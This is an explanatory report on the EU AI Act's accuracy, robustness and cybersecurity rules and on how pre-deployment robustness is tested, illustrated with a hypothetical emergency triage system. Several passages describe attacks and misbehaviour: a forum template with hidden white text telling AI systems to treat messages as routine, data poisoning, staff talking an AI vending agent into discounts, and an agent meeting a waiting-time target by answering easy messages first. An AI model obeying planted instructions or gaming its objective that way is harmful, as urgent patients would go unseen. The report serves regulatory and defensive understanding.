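# Technical robustness requirements and pre-deployment testing for AI products

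## How European law treats AI systems as products

European guidance on artificial intelligence includes a requirement for technical robustness, which means that an AI system must reliably behave as intended, prevent unacceptable harm and withstand attack. An expert group set out this requirement in ethics guidelines for the European Commission in 2019, and much of it has since become law. Developers try to show that a system meets it mainly through pre-deployment testing, which covers all testing before a system or model goes on the market or into use.

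The most important law here is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. For the systems it treats as high-risk, it is a product-safety law. The EU had used the same scheme for decades on toys, lifts and medical devices, and legislators extended it to software that learns from data. The Act is easiest to understand by starting with the older scheme.

### The product-safety scheme

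European product legislation contains only "essential requirements", which describe a result and leave the means open. Toy law, for instance, forbids parts that a child under three could choke on. Experts from industry and elsewhere then work out the measurable details in standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. For toys, the standard uses a test cylinder about 32 millimetres across, and a part that fits entirely inside it is too small.

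A technical standard of this kind becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission has requested it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers do not have to follow it, but those who do get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Before a product is sold, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. For many products the manufacturer does this alone, but for riskier ones an outside organisation called a "notified body" has to take part. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement and does not by itself show that anyone independent has tested the product. After sale, national market surveillance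 authorities can inspect products and order them off the market.

High-risk AI systems go through the same steps, but the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and nothing yet defines "appropriate" the way the cylinder defines "small". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated by its research service in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for AI had appeared by then, and it covers how a provider organises its quality management.

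### Systems, models, providers and deployers

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (*Article 3*, European Commission online copy). The system may adapt after release but does not have to.

An AI model is the trained component of an AI system that turns an input into an output. It becomes a system when someone adds what people need to use it. The European Commission gives a user interface as an example in its explanation of how the Act covers AI agents. GPT is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around it.

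The duties of people and companies depend on their role. The two most important roles are provider and deployer, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces their definitions. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer, and the company that sold it is the provider. Providers have most of the testing duties.

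### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. High-risk systems come next and must meet the product requirements. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, and the lowest level covers everything else. The Commission expects most AI systems to pose limited risk or none.

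One of the two ways a system can become high-risk is through Annex I of the Act, which lists existing product laws. A system qualifies if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. For cars, aircraft and, since a change in 2026, machinery, the Act applies only indirectly, and each sector's rules have to incorporate its requirements.

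The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The listed uses include exam scoring, credit scoring and sorting job applications. A provider can still conclude that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but it must document that assessment before release and register the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, covers these judgements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

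Both routes depend on what a system is for, regardless of how capable it is. Most consumer chatbots are therefore not high-risk systems, because general conversation is neither a listed use nor a safety function in a regulated product. Their providers have lighter duties, chiefly to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. But a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the corresponding duties.

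The Act does consider capability in its separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many different systems. It classifies the most capable as general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the 2024 text presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, mitigate the risks and answer to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. These duties apply even when a chatbot built on the model is lightly regulated as a system.

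### From ethics guidelines to the Digital Omnibus

The 2019 guidelines were voluntary. In 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a policy document that prepares legislation, proposing binding requirements for high-risk AI and a conformity assessment before sale. A draft law followed in 2021. The legal scholar Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that governments elsewhere were mostly issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations at the time. The EU chose binding rules instead. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were set to start in stages.

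The Code of Practice for general-purpose models was published in July 2025. Providers can voluntarily use it to show that they meet the Act's duties on models. Its measures include an internal division of responsibility for systemic risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses in detail. The Code is weaker than a harmonised standard because following it gives no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

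The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. It postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty.

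In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union legislators gave two main reasons for postponing the duties. The first was that the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late. The second was that applying the duties on the original date would, in their view, have raised companies' costs by more than keeping that date justified. The standards were indeed late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, reached the Official Journal only in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. In November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how AI standards are developed, according to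 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The main criticism of the Omnibus is that it delays the Act's requirements but solves little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and will still do so in 2027. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the European consumer organisation BEUC saw the deal as weakening key protections, while the industry associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE had wanted deeper simplification.

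The delay solves the lack of standards only if the standards are ready by the new dates. Those dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if CEN and CENELEC are late again. The delay also brings another sixteen months of launches under an exemption. Under the amended Article 111, a type of high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the relevant date stays outside the requirements until its design changes significantly. If even one unit is sold before that date, the provider may go on selling identical ones. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The wider exemption gives the consumer groups' complaint some force. How much depends on what authorities come to regard as a significant change, since most software firms update their products all the time.

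### What already applies

The timetable now looks like this.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most other remaining rules; enforcement, including against providers of general-purpose models |
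| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I |

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not require the provider of a CV-sorting tool to show that the tool is robust. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk does have to evaluate the model, and the Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Older law still applies alongside the Act, so a medical device that contains AI already has to satisfy the medical-device rules.

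### A triage system and the vocabulary of testing

Suppose a company sells emergency-care services a system that ranks patients' messages by urgency. One regional service uses it for 200,000 messages a year, or about 550 a day. Nurses read every message, but in the order the system sets, so a patient ranked too low waits longer. The main danger is that this happens to someone who needs help at once. If it happened with one message in 10,000, it would affect 20 patients a year, and with one in 1,000 it would affect 200.

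The company is the provider and the emergency service is the deployer. The system is almost certainly high-risk because Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes that the Commission's draft guidelines discuss such systems. Software that informs decisions about treatment may also count as a medical device, which would bring it under Annex I. Under the Omnibus, the provider of a system that falls under both annexes follows the conformity assessment in the medical-device rules. The Omnibus does not expressly specify which of the two starting dates applies, though on a literal reading the earlier one does. This example assumes that the company launches after August 2028, when both dates have passed and the requirements apply in full.

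Before the launch the company will want to test, and the people who do this work have their own terms for it.

- A **test set** is a collection of examples with known answers that developers keep out of training and use to measure the finished system, such as 5,000 old messages that doctors have graded for urgency.
- A **benchmark** is a test set with a fixed scoring rule that many developers share, so that they can compare their systems.
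- In **red teaming**, people or other AI systems deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave.
- **Verification** is the check that a system meets its written specification.
- **Validation** is the check that the system does the job its users actually need, although in machine learning "validation data" usually means data for tuning a model during development.
- **Distribution shift** is a difference between the data from training or testing and the data that the system meets in use, as when a new virus brings in messages about unfamiliar symptoms.
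- An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has designed, often by a very small alteration, to make the model give a wrong answer.

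## What technical robustness means in the 2019 guidelines and in the AI Act

The requirement for technical robustness comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the European Commission set up in June 2018. In a first draft of its guidelines, dated December 2018, the group wrote that trustworthy AI needs an ethical purpose and must also be "technically robust and reliable", because people who mean well can still do harm if they have not mastered the technology. The draft drew more than 500 comments. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the final version, came out on 8 April and contains seven requirements, among them human oversight, privacy, transparency, and "technical robustness and safety".

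Under the guidelines, developers should take a preventive approach to risk. A system should behave as intended and cause as little unintended harm as possible, even when its surroundings change or other people or machines act against it. The group divided the requirement into four parts. In July 2020 it added a self-assessment checklist, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, with questions on each part. Organisations had tested an earlier version in the second half of 2019, and the group held fifty in-depth interviews with companies about it.

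### The four parts of the requirement

Resilience to attack and security means that outsiders should not be able to exploit weaknesses in the system's data, its model or the computers it runs on. ALTAI asks companies whether they assessed the attacks their system could be vulnerable to. Its examples are data poisoning (manipulating the training data), model evasion (making the model classify an input as the attacker wishes) and model inversion (working out the model's parameters). In the triage example, someone might slip a few hundred old messages with false urgency grades into the training data. If the messages all came from patients of one clinic, the finished system could rank that clinic's patients too low for months before anybody noticed.

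The guidelines' part on fallback plans and general safety covers what happens when something goes wrong. For example, the system can switch from a statistical method to fixed rules or ask for a human operator before it continues. The necessary protection depends on the size of the risk. One ALTAI question is whether the company planned for faults with "a duplicated system or another parallel system". The triage company could let the nurses' screen revert to order of arrival whenever the model stops responding. About 23 messages arrive in an hour, so nurses could manage a short outage. Over a weekend they would face 1,100 messages not sorted by urgency, and a simple rule that puts messages with words like "chest pain" at the top would be a better fallback.

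The guidelines define accuracy as the ability to make correct judgements, predictions or recommendations, and say that a system that cannot avoid occasional errors should be able to indicate how likely they are. ALTAI asks whether low accuracy could have critical or damaging consequences, and notes in a footnote that accuracy may be the wrong metric for some applications. For example, if 2% of the triage system's 200,000 messages a year are urgent, a system that labelled every message non-urgent would be right 98% of the time but miss all 4,000 urgent messages. The company therefore has to count missed emergencies separately from false alarms, as the footnote suggests.

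The guidelines call a system reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time or number of uses. A system is reproducible if it behaves in the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. ALTAI asks whether the company tested which contexts or conditions affect reproducibility. This matters if the triage system uses a large language model, since such models often pick at random among likely outputs. The same message might come third in the queue on one run and fortieth on the next, and a tester who ran each message only once would miss the difference.

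The parts were only loosely separated from the start. In ALTAI, the group moved fallback plans from the part on safety to the part on reliability. It also described the whole requirement slightly differently, as dependability (delivering a service that people can justifiably trust) and resilience to change.

### The guidelines on testing

The expert group thought that traditional testing is not enough for AI, because AI systems are not deterministic and depend on their context, and because some failures appear only when a system processes sufficiently realistic data.

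In conventional software, a programmer might write a rule that gives patients over 75 a higher priority. A tester can check the rule at ages 74, 75 and 76 and read the code to confirm that nothing else affects it. A trained model has no such line of code to inspect. It may prioritise a 76-year-old correctly in one message and wrongly in another that mentions a holiday, and nobody can predict which words will change the result. The group therefore wanted developers to test early, to cover the data and the behaviour of the whole system, to consider red teaming, and to keep monitoring after release.

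The 2019 guidelines also call for more extensive testing and stricter governance the less oversight people can exercise over a system, other things being equal. As long as nurses read every message, a patient whom the triage system ranks too low still reaches a nurse. If the emergency service let the system close the lowest-ranked tenth of messages with an automatic reply, nurses would no longer see 20,000 messages a year. If one in 1,000 of those came from someone who needed help at once, 20 urgent patients a year would never reach a nurse. The old tests would no longer be enough, even though the model had not changed.

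Oversight can replace testing only to the extent that people catch the errors. A nurse who has learned to trust the ranking may skim the bottom of the list. Under its separate heading on human oversight, ALTAI asks whether the company has procedures to keep users from relying too much on the system. If the triage company has none, the presence of nurses gives it little reason to test less.

### Requirements without a pass mark

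A company can answer every ALTAI question and still not know whether its system is good enough to sell. Many of the questions are only about whether the company did something. A company can answer yes to "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" after one afternoon of testing or after six months. ALTAI also asks whether the company defined its own risk metrics and risk levels for each use. One triage company might accept 20 misranked emergencies a year and another 200, and both could complete the list honestly. Organisations may also add or leave out elements of the list as they see fit. In its disclaimer, the High-Level Expert Group on AI gives no guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

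The group could not have set one threshold that worked for every system, because people can live with a film recommender that is wrong one time in ten but would not accept that from a triage system. Even so, a company still has no method for finding its own threshold. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the group, took a more favourable view in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, writing that the guidelines provide "a clear benchmark" for judging responsible development. That is fair for the topics a company should cover, since one with no fallback plan has visibly left something out, but it is harder to defend for the level of performance a system should reach.

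The guidelines shaped binding law. The AI Act's preamble states that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 7* page records. Lawmakers also wanted the seven principles to serve as a basis for codes of conduct and encouraged standards bodies to draw on them. Ethics guidelines cannot force a product off the market, but once the Act's duties apply, a provider of a high-risk system that neglects accuracy, robustness or security risks an order to withdraw it.

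But the reply does not fully answer the objection, because the lawmakers adopted the guidelines' topics and, like the guidelines, set no pass mark. Until standards define the "appropriate" level that the Act requires, each provider has to work out what level is appropriate for its own product.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The binding text is Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces its five paragraphs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) takes the 2026 amendments into account and still quotes the article's main provisions in their 2024 wording.

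Paragraph 1 imposes a general duty on providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act defines none of the three qualities. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The intended purpose includes uses the provider describes in its advertising. If the triage company promotes its product to children's clinics, the system has to perform appropriately on messages about children, even if the company tested it only on messages about adults.

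Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, together with metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for the science of measurement. Recital 74 mentions EU law on weighing and measuring instruments in this connection. That law limits the error of a shop's scales, whereas paragraph 2 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of ways to measure AI.

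Paragraph 3 requires providers to state the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and foreseeable circumstances that could change them. The emergency service can use these figures to compare products. Paragraph 3 sets no minimum level, so a provider that declares a poor figure complies with it, although it may still breach paragraph 1.

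**Paragraph 4** covers robustness. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. For a triage system, an organisational measure might be to have a nurse check the bottom of the queue every hour.

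Paragraph 4 mentions redundancy as a technical measure, meaning that a second component can do the job if the first one fails. Suppose the triage model ranks an urgent patient too low once in every 1,000 messages, or 200 times a year. A separate keyword check that catches nine out of ten of these mistakes would leave 20. If misspelt messages confuse both the model and the check, the check may catch only half, leaving 100. A backup therefore helps most when it fails for different reasons than the model does. The AI Act's *Recital 75* also suggests fail-safe plans, by which a system safely interrupts its work when it detects an anomaly or is operating outside set boundaries. The triage system could hand over to a nurse whenever a message arrives in a language the company never tested.

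Providers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a triage system might learn from how soon each patient received treatment. If it wrongly ranks a patient low, that patient is treated late, the record then looks like that of a harmless case, and the system learns to rank similar patients low as well.

Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must address data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with a ready-made component that the provider builds on), adversarial examples, and confidentiality attacks, such as attempts to extract patients' old messages from the model. The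 list ends with "model flaws", which is an odd entry because a flaw can exist without an attacker.

### How the Act divided the older requirement

The 2019 guidelines put protection against accidents, protection against attack, and accuracy under one heading. The Act separates them into robustness, cybersecurity, and accuracy. In Article 15, robustness concerns unintended errors and faults. More generally, it is the ability to maintain a stated level of performance when inputs or conditions change. Cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks by outsiders.

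| Part of the 2019 requirement | Closest match in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Resilience to attack and security | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
| Fallback plan | Robustness, Article 15(4) |
| General safety | Risk management, Article 9, and partly robustness |
| Accuracy | Accuracy, Article 15(1) to (3) |
| Reliability | Consistent performance, Article 15(1), and partly robustness |
| Reproducibility | None in Article 15 |

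Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that is covered by the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products, and meets them, counts as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirement. The provider still has to show separately that the system meets the Act's robustness and accuracy requirements.

Recital 27 of the AI Act summarises the 2019 principles and keeps their wider meaning of technical robustness. In that recital, technical robustness and safety includes robustness when problems occur, resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance, and as little unintended harm as possible. The summary omits accuracy. Recital 75 uses "technical robustness" more narrowly, for errors, faults and unexpected situations, and does not mention attackers. A provider's legal duties come from the articles, which the recitals only help to interpret, and recital 27 describes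 the seven principles as non-binding. A voluntary code of conduct based on recital 27 would use the wider meaning.

Article 15 omits the guidelines' phrase that a system should behave "as intended". Suppose the triage company replaces its ranking model with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, and instructs it to keep the average waiting time low. The agent could do this by answering the easy messages first. The most urgent patients would then wait longest, even though no component had failed and the agent had followed its instruction. This would plainly violate the 2019 requirement, but it is open to argument whether it would be an "error, fault or inconsistency" under paragraph 4.

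Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 15 is a poor fit for agents, partly because accuracy presupposes a correct answer and many tasks for agents have none. Their example is an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They consider robustness the most suitable of the Act's concepts because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions, but they object that the Act treats it mainly as a matter of technical faults, backups and shutdowns. For systems that change after release, the Act deals almost only with biased feedback. They think it largely leaves out changes in an agent's objectives and the pursuit of goals by unintended means.

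The recitals leave some room for a broader reading. Recital 75 refers to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that results from limitations of the system, and an agent that neglects urgent patients fits that description well. A provider would also have to consider the problem under the separate risk management duty in Article 9. So the Act probably covers the triage agent, though less clearly than the guidelines did.

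### Unclear terms in Article 15

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". These standards can lead to different products. Suppose the company receives 200,000 triage messages a year, one in ten of them heavily misspelt, and has two versions of its system. Version A ranks an urgent patient too low in 1 of 1,000 clean messages and 5 of 1,000 misspelt ones. Version B, which the company trained on artificial typing errors, does so in 1.4 of 1,000 clean messages and 2 of 1,000 misspelt ones. Over a year, A makes 180 + 100 = 280 such mistakes and B makes 252 + 40 = 292. Version B is more resilient, because its performance drops less when the spelling gets worse, but it ranks twelve more urgent patients too low.

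A literal reading of paragraph 4 would push the company towards version B, but it is more plausible that paragraph 1 sets the standard and paragraph 4 describes what to aim for within it. Article 8 of the Act makes all the requirements for high-risk systems subject to the intended purpose and the state of the art, and on the literal reading the word "appropriate" would add nothing to the robustness requirement. EU law on medical devices raised a similar difficulty with the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible", and legislators added that the reduction must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The AI Act has no such sentence, so a cautious provider cannot be certain which reading is correct.

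The duty to perform "consistently" throughout the "lifecycle" is also unclear, as the Act explains neither word. Gardhouse and colleagues note that in practice people usually assess consistency by measuring how accuracy or robustness varies over time, so the assessment has the same weaknesses as those measures. The Act also does not say how much variation is allowed. One triage system might make one serious mistake per 1,000 messages in every month of the year. Another might make 0.5 per 1,000 in eleven months and 6.5 per 1,000 in the month of a winter flu wave. If each system handles 200,000 messages a year, spread evenly across the months, both make 200 mistakes, but the second makes about 108 of them in a single month. It seems reasonable to call the second system inconsistent, yet both have the same annual average.

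The Act does not define "lifecycle". It could begin with the first design or the first sale, and end when the provider stops sending updates or when the last customer switches the system off. Other articles use "lifetime", also without a definition. The length of this period matters a lot to a company that tests before release. If an emergency service may use the product for eight years, the company has to design it for symptoms, slang and devices that do not yet exist and that no test set contains. Paragraph 1 therefore requires something like a forecast, which providers can support with monitoring and updates but cannot prove on launch day.

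Article 15 applies to systems, but machine-learning researchers mostly test models. A typical experiment alters the inputs to a model and counts how many of its answers change. The triage system also includes the form in which patients write, perhaps a spelling corrector, the keyword check and the nurses' screen. These parts can make the system more robust than the model, as when the keyword check catches an emergency that the model missed, or less robust. If the form cuts off messages after 500 characters, a patient who mentions chest pain after that point is in danger however good the model is. A robustness score for the model is useful evidence, but the company still has to test the assembled product.

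Cybersecurity has a broader meaning in the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 than in the AI Act. The 2019 law defines it as the activities necessary to protect networks, information systems and the people they affect from cyber threats, which can be any events that might cause damage, including accidents. Article 15(5) of the AI Act covers only attempts by unauthorised outsiders to interfere with a system. If a flooded data centre shuts down the triage system, the event falls under cybersecurity in the 2019 law but under robustness in the AI Act. Article 42 of the AI Act lets a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act support a presumption that a system meets the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15, so a company with such a certificate might believe it had covered accidents too. The definitions may change, since the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* summary describes a proposal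 to repeal and replace the 2019 law.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It contains no general requirement of accuracy or robustness. If the triage company builds its product on such a model, the model's provider has to protect the model from theft but does not have to ensure that it handles misspelt symptoms correctly. That remains the triage company's task, although the company did not train the model and may know little about its weaknesses.

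According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Omnibus requires the original provider of an AI system to help a company that turns the system into a high-risk one. The provider must give the company technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

### Three borderline cases

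No court has yet considered the borders between accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, because the duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification do not cover these borders either. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that further guidelines on compliance would follow. Until then, providers have to work from the text of the Act.

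In the first case, a patient mistypes "chets pain" and the system ranks the message low. The error was unintentional and arose from interaction with a person, so paragraph 4 on robustness seems to apply. But patients in pain often make typing errors, and a triage system is meant to read their messages, so one could equally treat the mistake as a failure of accuracy. The classification depends on which conditions the provider regards as normal. If the company sold version A from the earlier example and measured accuracy only on clean messages, it would declare one serious mistake per 1,000, or 200 a year. If it included misspelt messages in their usual proportion, the figure would be 1.4 per 1,000, or 280 a year. Recital 74 supports declaring the higher figure, because it refers to the actual context of use and warns against misleading statements. The company could then report separately how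 much worse the system performs on misspelt messages, as a measure of robustness.

In the second case, a patient with a sore throat writes that he cannot breathe in order to be seen sooner. Paragraph 5 fits him poorly, although he deliberately alters the system's output. The emergency service invited him to write, so he is hardly an "unauthorised third party", and recital 76 of the AI Act refers to "malicious" third parties. He also has not exploited a technical weakness, since a nurse who read the same words would probably have put him first too.

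Robustness is the better category. Paragraph 4 does not contain the word "unintended"; readers infer that limit from the contrast with paragraph 5. A mismatch between a patient's message and his condition can reasonably count as an inconsistency that comes from interaction with people. The problem may not show up in the accuracy figure. If doctors graded the test messages by reading them, they would have graded exaggerated ones as urgent too, and only a comparison with later diagnoses would show the error. The effect on other patients can be substantial. If 2% of senders exaggerate enough to reach the top of the queue, nurses handle 11 such messages a day and, at three minutes each, spend 33 minutes on them while real emergencies wait.

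Gardhouse and colleagues describe a commercial parallel in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending business in its office, and employees talked it into steep discounts. When the Wall Street Journal tried an improved version at its headquarters, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but the case shows that authorised users can manipulate a system too, so a provider who prepares only for unauthorised outsiders would miss them.

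The third case involves text planted by an outsider. Someone posts a template for describing symptoms on a patients' forum, with a line in invisible white letters instructing AI systems to treat the message as routine. Patients copy the template into their messages without noticing the line. If the triage system uses a language model, it may follow this instruction, because such models do not reliably separate the text they should assess from instructions they should follow. Paragraph 5 fits this case well, because the outsider has no permission to influence the ranking and exploits a weakness of the system with an input designed to cause a mistake. This holds even though the patients who send the line are allowed to use the service.

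The same weakness falls under paragraph 4 if no attacker is involved. Suppose an employer's mail program adds a footer to every message its staff send: "This is a routine message and needs no urgent reply." The model reads the footer and ranks a message about a heart attack low. The same test would find the weakness, but proof of good cybersecurity would not cover the footer. Taken literally, the Act is stricter about this accident than about the attack, because it requires the system to be as resilient as possible to the footer but requires measures against the attacker only to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

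## How robustness is measured

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness but contains no method for measuring it. Testers make changes to a system's input or surroundings, called perturbations, and record how much worse the system performs. Typing errors are perturbations for the triage system, and fog is one for a car's camera. The result depends heavily on which perturbations the testers choose and how they score performance, so two honest testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

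### Robustness of what, and robustness to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, so testers have to specify what must stay stable (the "robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand (the "robustness to what").

The system's performance at its task must stay stable, and there are several ways to score it. Recall is the share of urgent messages that the triage system finds. Precision is the share of messages it marks as urgent that really are urgent. Improving one often worsens the other. Tamponi and colleagues give the examples of a video filter for children, which should let through only harmless videos even if it blocks some acceptable ones, and a shop, which may put up with false alarms if its system catches most shoplifters. The triage system is more like the shop's, because a nurse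 can correct a false alarm in a few minutes, but a missed heart attack may stay at the bottom of the queue.

The relevant perturbations depend on three things, which the paper calls drivers: the use case, the data and the model. The use case includes the field, the task and the surroundings. Patients write to the triage system on phones, often in pain, so typing errors and missing words matter a great deal. The type of data matters because images can suffer from noise, blur or bad weather, whereas text can change at the level of letters, words or whole sentences. Models also differ in their weak points. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack. If the triage company replaced a simple word-counting model with a large language model, it would have to add hidden instructions to its list of perturbations.

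Researchers usually separate natural robustness, which concerns changes that arise on their own, from adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to mislead the model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches natural robustness to Article 15(4) of the Act and adversarial robustness to Article 15(5). A research paper on "robustness" may therefore be evidence about what the Act calls cybersecurity.

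Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of image classifiers to show how much robustness tests can differ. Both classifiers are neural networks of the same general type. One learned to recognise a kidney cancer from tissue images in The Cancer Genome Atlas, and its developers tested it on images from Aachen with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The other learned to recognise tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, and its developers tested it on American X-rays, without any attacks. Both teams measured how well the classifier separated sick from healthy patients before and after the attacks or the switch to American X-rays. A good result on either test would give no evidence about the risk that the other covers.

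The tuberculosis test is also hard to interpret. The Shenzhen images show confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones show features associated with the disease and include other lung abnormalities. If the classifier did worse on the American images, the cause could be the different patients or the different meaning of the labels.

### The drop in performance

The simplest measure compares performance on ordinary data, D, with performance on perturbed data, D′. If M stands for the chosen metric, the drop is

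Δ = M(D) − M(D′)

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) includes this measure in ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard for neural networks. Under the draft, a smaller drop means a more robust system. The drop is easy to measure and requires no access to the model's internals, so a company can apply it to the finished product. However, it is an average over the perturbed data and does not indicate how good the system was to begin with.

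Suppose the triage company has two new candidate versions of its product, again called A and B, and now measures the share of urgent messages each one finds. About 4,000 urgent messages arrive in a year, and one in ten is heavily misspelt.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases found, clean messages | 96% | 90% |
| Urgent cases found, misspelt messages | 92% | 89% |
| Drop | 4 points | 1 point |
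| Urgent cases missed in a year | 144 + 32 = 176 | 360 + 44 = 404 |

Version B's performance drops less, so it is more robust by this measure. But version A performs better on both clean and misspelt messages, and it misses 228 fewer urgent cases a year. Under ISO's draft, a system counts as robust to a perturbation if its drop in performance is below a threshold set beforehand. With a threshold of 2 points, version B would pass and version A would fail. The result would be reversed if the company instead required at least 91% on misspelt messages.

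The drop is still useful as a warning about conditions worse than those in the test. If version A lost another 4 points and version B another 1 each time the same amount of typing errors was added, both would find 88% of urgent cases at twice the tested amount. At three times that amount, version B would find 87% and version A 84%. Real losses may not grow so evenly, and the company would have to test that.

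Nolte and colleagues note that the Act does not specify what role accuracy should play in measuring robustness. A provider could therefore present version B's small drop as its robustness figure. But the Act also requires the instructions for use to include the accuracy level, so a careful buyer would notice that version B starts from only 90%.

### Worst-case performance

An average can hide rare but serious failures. To find them, testers define a set S(x) of allowed variants for each message x, such as all versions with one pair of neighbouring letters swapped. They then count a message as correct only if the system handles every variant correctly. For n messages, with correct answers y, worst-case performance is

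W = (1/n) × Σ min c(x′, y)

The sum runs over the n messages, and the minimum runs over all variants x′ in S(x). The score c is 1 if the system's answer to the variant is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

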